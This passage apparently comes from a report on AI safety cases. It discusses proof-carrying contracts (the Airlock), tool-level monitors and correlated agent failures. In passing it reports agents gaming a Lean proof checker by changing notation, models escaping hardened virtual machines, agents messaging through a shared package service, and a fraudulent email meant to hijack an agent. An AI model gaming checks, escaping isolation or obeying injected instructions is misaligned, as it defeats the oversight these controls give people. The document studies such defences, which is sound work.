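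Thezvi approves of the four organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of the promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. This is a serious limitation for a safety case. In July, particular teams had the evidence against the isolation claim, and evaluators who see only what they need to answer a chosen question could miss such evidence as easily as OpenAI's leaders did.

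## Contracts enforced at an AI agent's tools

Apollo's four claims concern how a model behaves, and even a narrow update can change that. A guarantee placed outside the model would avoid this problem. An agent can spend money or send documents only through its tools, so a program that controls the tools could block any action that breaks an agreement. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose such a program, the Airlock, in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, whose subtitle refers to "Commitments AI Agents Cannot Break". Before the Airlock runs a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps the agreement.

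### A travel contract

In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses that must hold at every moment:

- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, from an AI model and prompt that both parties chose beforehand.

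The contract also sets a goal of confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa. Once the agent proves it has reached the goal, the Airlock pays the agency 300 euros without asking the family again. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets this money back. The contract lists the tools, describes what each can do, and specifies what the agent may see.

In a sample session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the required statement is false, no valid proof exists, and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, which is recorded and returned when it asks again. Later, a fraudulent email instructs the agent to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. The Airlock only checks proofs about ratings and recipients, so it does not have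 to detect the commission or the fraud.

### What the agent has to prove

Each tool has a model, D, of its possible effects. D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i, starting from state s, may pass through or end in state s′. If C stands for all the clauses together, a call is admissible when two things are true:

- there is at least one s′ for which D(i, s, s′) holds
- every such s′ satisfies C

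Without the first condition, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, just as a component meets any contract whose assumption is false.

The agent may not know the exact state, so it has to prove that the call is admissible from every state that satisfies the clauses and matches what it can see. Suppose it has committed 900 euros and wants to commit another 500. At every point during the call, the total will be either 900 or 1,400 euros, so the budget clause holds. If the agent could see only that the total so far was between 900 and 1,300 euros, it would have to assume 1,300 and could commit at most 700 more.

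The agent, or a separate program working for it, writes the proof in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, and a small checker verifies it. The Airlock formulates the statement to be proved. This matters because agents have already cheated a Lean submission system by changing the notation in which a statement was written, as Ciliberto and colleagues mention.

While the agent prepares its proof, the Airlock runs a control routine that keeps the clauses true or ends the contract. Its designers prove once, before the start, that it can do this. Suppose cloud jobs have a budget of 100 euros and have cost 90 so far. They cost up to 2 euros a minute and take up to three minutes to stop. The routine can wait two more minutes before stopping them, because the bill will then be at most 94 euros and stopping will add at most 6. The agent's proof has to cover any changes that occur while the routine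 runs, up to a number of steps the agent chooses.

The agent has more freedom under this scheme than under fixed rules. A limit of 600 euros a night would protect the travel budget, but it would rule out a stay of one night at 900 euros and two at 500, which is also within budget. The proof also covers every moment of a call. By contrast, *Agent Contracts* (2026), a proposal for limiting agents' resource use, can stop further calls once an agent has exceeded its budget, but it can't stop a single call from exceeding it.

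### Coverage, fidelity and adequacy

The proofs are about records and models, so three further conditions are needed to apply them to the world. Coverage requires each tool's model to include every state that can occur while the tool runs, including those that other people cause. Fidelity requires the records to remain true of the world throughout. Adequacy requires the world to be safe, in the sense the parties specified, whenever the records are true and satisfy the clauses.

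The paper shows how this works for payments. The Airlock records each payment instruction and its spending limit before it sends the instruction to the payment provider. For every instruction, fidelity then means that

amount charged ≤ limit issued ≤ limit recorded

Adding up all the instructions shows that the total charged cannot exceed the total recorded, which the budget clause keeps at or below 2,000 euros. If the Airlock recorded a payment only when the receipt arrived, a merchant could charge money before the Airlock had recorded it.

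Whether the first inequality holds depends on the provider. If the provider lets charges exceed a limit by 10%, instructions for 900, 500 and 500 euros can lead to charges totalling 2,090 euros. The recorded total would be 1,900 euros, even though every proof was correct. The Airlock would have to add the 10% to each limit it records.

### Two modules combined and used as one

Proving coverage and fidelity again for every contract would take a lot of work, so Ciliberto and colleagues package tools, models and proofs in capability modules. Each module also has an idle tool, which describes what may change while the module's other tools are not running.

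Their composition example has five modules. M3 and M4 are combined and extended to make M5, which is then combined with M1 and M2. For illustration, let M3 handle payments, M4 bookings, M1 a mailbox and M2 documents. The construction has five steps:

1. **Prove each module separately.** The proofs for the payment module assume, for example, that only the Airlock can issue instructions.
2. **Combine payments and bookings.** The two modules must describe separate records and separate parts of the world. Running one may change the other only in ways that the other's idle tool allows. A merchant may charge an earlier payment instruction during a booking, because the payment module allows for this. A hotel that charges a stored card without an instruction would break the condition.
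3. **Extend the result to make M5.** The extension adds a register that links each booking to its payment, and a tool that makes both. Engineers have to show that the old tools still have only their original effects, leave the register alone and keep its entries true. The new tool needs its own proof of coverage, and it must keep both the old and the new records true.
4. **Combine M5 with the mailbox and document modules.** M5 now counts as a single module, but the conditions from step 2 must hold again between it and the other two.
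5. **Add isolation.** If an agent can affect the system only through calls that the Airlock runs, the results hold for every agent.

The third step can fail even if nobody changes the register. An entry that means the hotel is still holding the room becomes false after a cancellation, though one that means only that the hotel confirmed the booking stays true.

Steps 2 and 4 rely on a theorem that a combination of modules has coverage and fidelity if every module does. The theorem requires every tool in the contract to be made up of tools from the modules, with a model that combines theirs. The condition on side effects ensures that any change in the combined system splits into changes that the modules' proofs already cover. The non-interference module in Kelly's avionics architecture does the same job.

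Some of the argument has to be made for the whole contract. If an agent can use two payment providers, a limit of 2,000 euros on each would let it spend 4,000 in total, so the clause has to limit the sum. A control routine that depends on information from several modules at once, such as a booking and a deadline, also needs a separate proof.

The theorem does not cover modules that share a resource or depend on each other's guarantees. Ciliberto and colleagues name existing theories that might extend it to such modules but do not work this out. They also consider only one agent under one contract, and leave the case of several agents that share resources to a second paper. The agents at OpenAI that exchanged messages through a shared package service would be an example of that case.

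### A change of access policy at a payment provider

The conditions for a whole contract form an assurance case, drawn as a tree. Coverage, fidelity and adequacy are at the top, together with the soundness of the checker, the control routine and the correct running of the Airlock. The conditions that support them are below. Each condition's colour shows whether the parties have proved it, made somebody responsible for it, reduced the risk that it fails, or accepted that risk. The colours in the paper are only illustrative.

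Suppose the payment provider starts to accept instructions by telephone as well as from the Airlock. Engineers can trace the effect up the tree:

1. The condition that only the Airlock can issue instructions is now false.
2. The payment module's fidelity depended on that condition, so its register may no longer list every instruction. Its coverage proof still holds, because that depends only on who can change the register.
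3. M5 contains the payment module, so its fidelity argument fails too, and so does that of the larger product.
4. Every contract that relies on any of these modules needs review. A contract that uses only the mailbox does not, unless the new payments can affect the mailbox.

This is a non-local change in Kelly's terms, and the tree shows how far it spreads. But the Airlock would not detect it. The agent's proofs refer to the records and models, which have not changed, so the checker would keep accepting the proofs. Somebody has to learn of the new policy and report it, which is a good reason to name a person responsible for each condition. The parties could also compare the register with the provider's statements, but this would reveal an unauthorised payment only after it was made.

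### Which harms a tool contract can prevent

Ciliberto and colleagues checked their definitions and proofs in Lean and published the code. They report no benchmark results, so their work doesn't yet show how often agents find the proofs in time or what resources this takes. They propose measuring both, and also counting rejected calls so that a system can't score well by rejecting everything.

The promise in the subtitle applies only to the clauses, and some harms are much easier to express as clauses than others:

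| Harm | Can the contract prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The agent overspends | Yes, if the records cover every possible charge |
| The agent sends the passport to a stranger | Yes, if every tool that can send it records the recipient |
| The flight and the hotel are for different dates | Only if somebody wrote a clause about dates |
| A misleading description earns a bad hotel a high rating | No, because the contract treats the rating as correct |
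| The agent gives a user dangerous instructions | Only as far as a judge of the text can recognise them |
| The agreement itself harms outsiders | No, unless the parties include a clause to protect them |

The misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues is mainly concerned with harm from dangerous instructions in an assistant's answers. A developer could treat each answer as a tool call and have another model judge it. The contract would then guarantee only that the judge had approved the answer, and a red team would still have to test how easily people can fool the judge.

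*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), a proposal for agents with hacking abilities, has the same limit. Its monitor enforces rules only about effects that are modelled in the contract and visible to the monitor, which the paper describes as "constrained effect execution, not intent inference". Defences that depend on the meaning of a message are only "best-effort".

Isolation is the weakest of the assumptions for a very capable agent. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest providing it with a container or a lightweight virtual machine that has no network connection, except to the company that runs the model if the contract allows it. They argue that none of their assumptions depends on the agent, so engineers can justify each one once and reuse the justification for any agent. The definition of isolation doesn't depend on the agent, but they are too optimistic about the evidence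 that a particular setup meets it. OpenAI's strongest models have since found ways out of hardened virtual machines, so engineers would have to test the isolation again as models improve.

### Contracts that monitor or measure

Other proposals require less of the agent and give weaker guarantees. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) turns assume-guarantee contracts into small programs that monitor an agent's sequence of tool calls. A contract might assume that a company's policy service provides valid authorisations, and guarantee that the agent never issues a refund before approval. The monitor blocks a refund attempted before approval, and it distinguishes a failed assumption from a broken guarantee.

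A monitor of this kind can't enforce every rule in advance. If the agent must eventually notify the customer after each refund, it can still comply until the session ends, so the monitor has no reason to block it earlier and can only record the failure afterwards. The monitor can check text only against fixed patterns, so a reworded message may get through.

Xiao and colleagues report that their monitor was competitive with AI judges and other safeguards on four benchmarks, and much faster per call. The monitor's verdict on the recorded calls is exact but does not prove that permitted calls have safe effects. Xiao and colleagues describe their work as a first step toward composing such contracts.

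In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measure how often agents keep their contracts and calculate a statistical lower limit on that rate for several agents working together. In their main experiment, one agent handed work to another in 18,000 tasks. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks in which at least one failed.

If each agent failed in 10% of tasks, this overlap would make both fail together in about 9.5% of all tasks, so a second agent added to catch the first one's mistakes would provide almost no protection. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly.

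Engineers can avoid assuming independence by adding up the doubts, as Barrett and colleagues did, but the result may be useless. If four agents are each 70% reliable, their 30% doubts add up to 120%, and the guaranteed reliability of the whole system is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a better limit by also measuring how often agents succeed together. In a four-stage example, using more of these measurements raised the guaranteed reliability from about 25% to 41%, which is still low and applies only to tasks like those in the test.

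Shared failures could also weaken a proof-carrying contract that relies on an AI model's judgement. If the travel agent and the hotel rater were copies of one model, the same misleading description might fool both. The Airlock would then accept a correct proof that the hotel's rating was at least 7.
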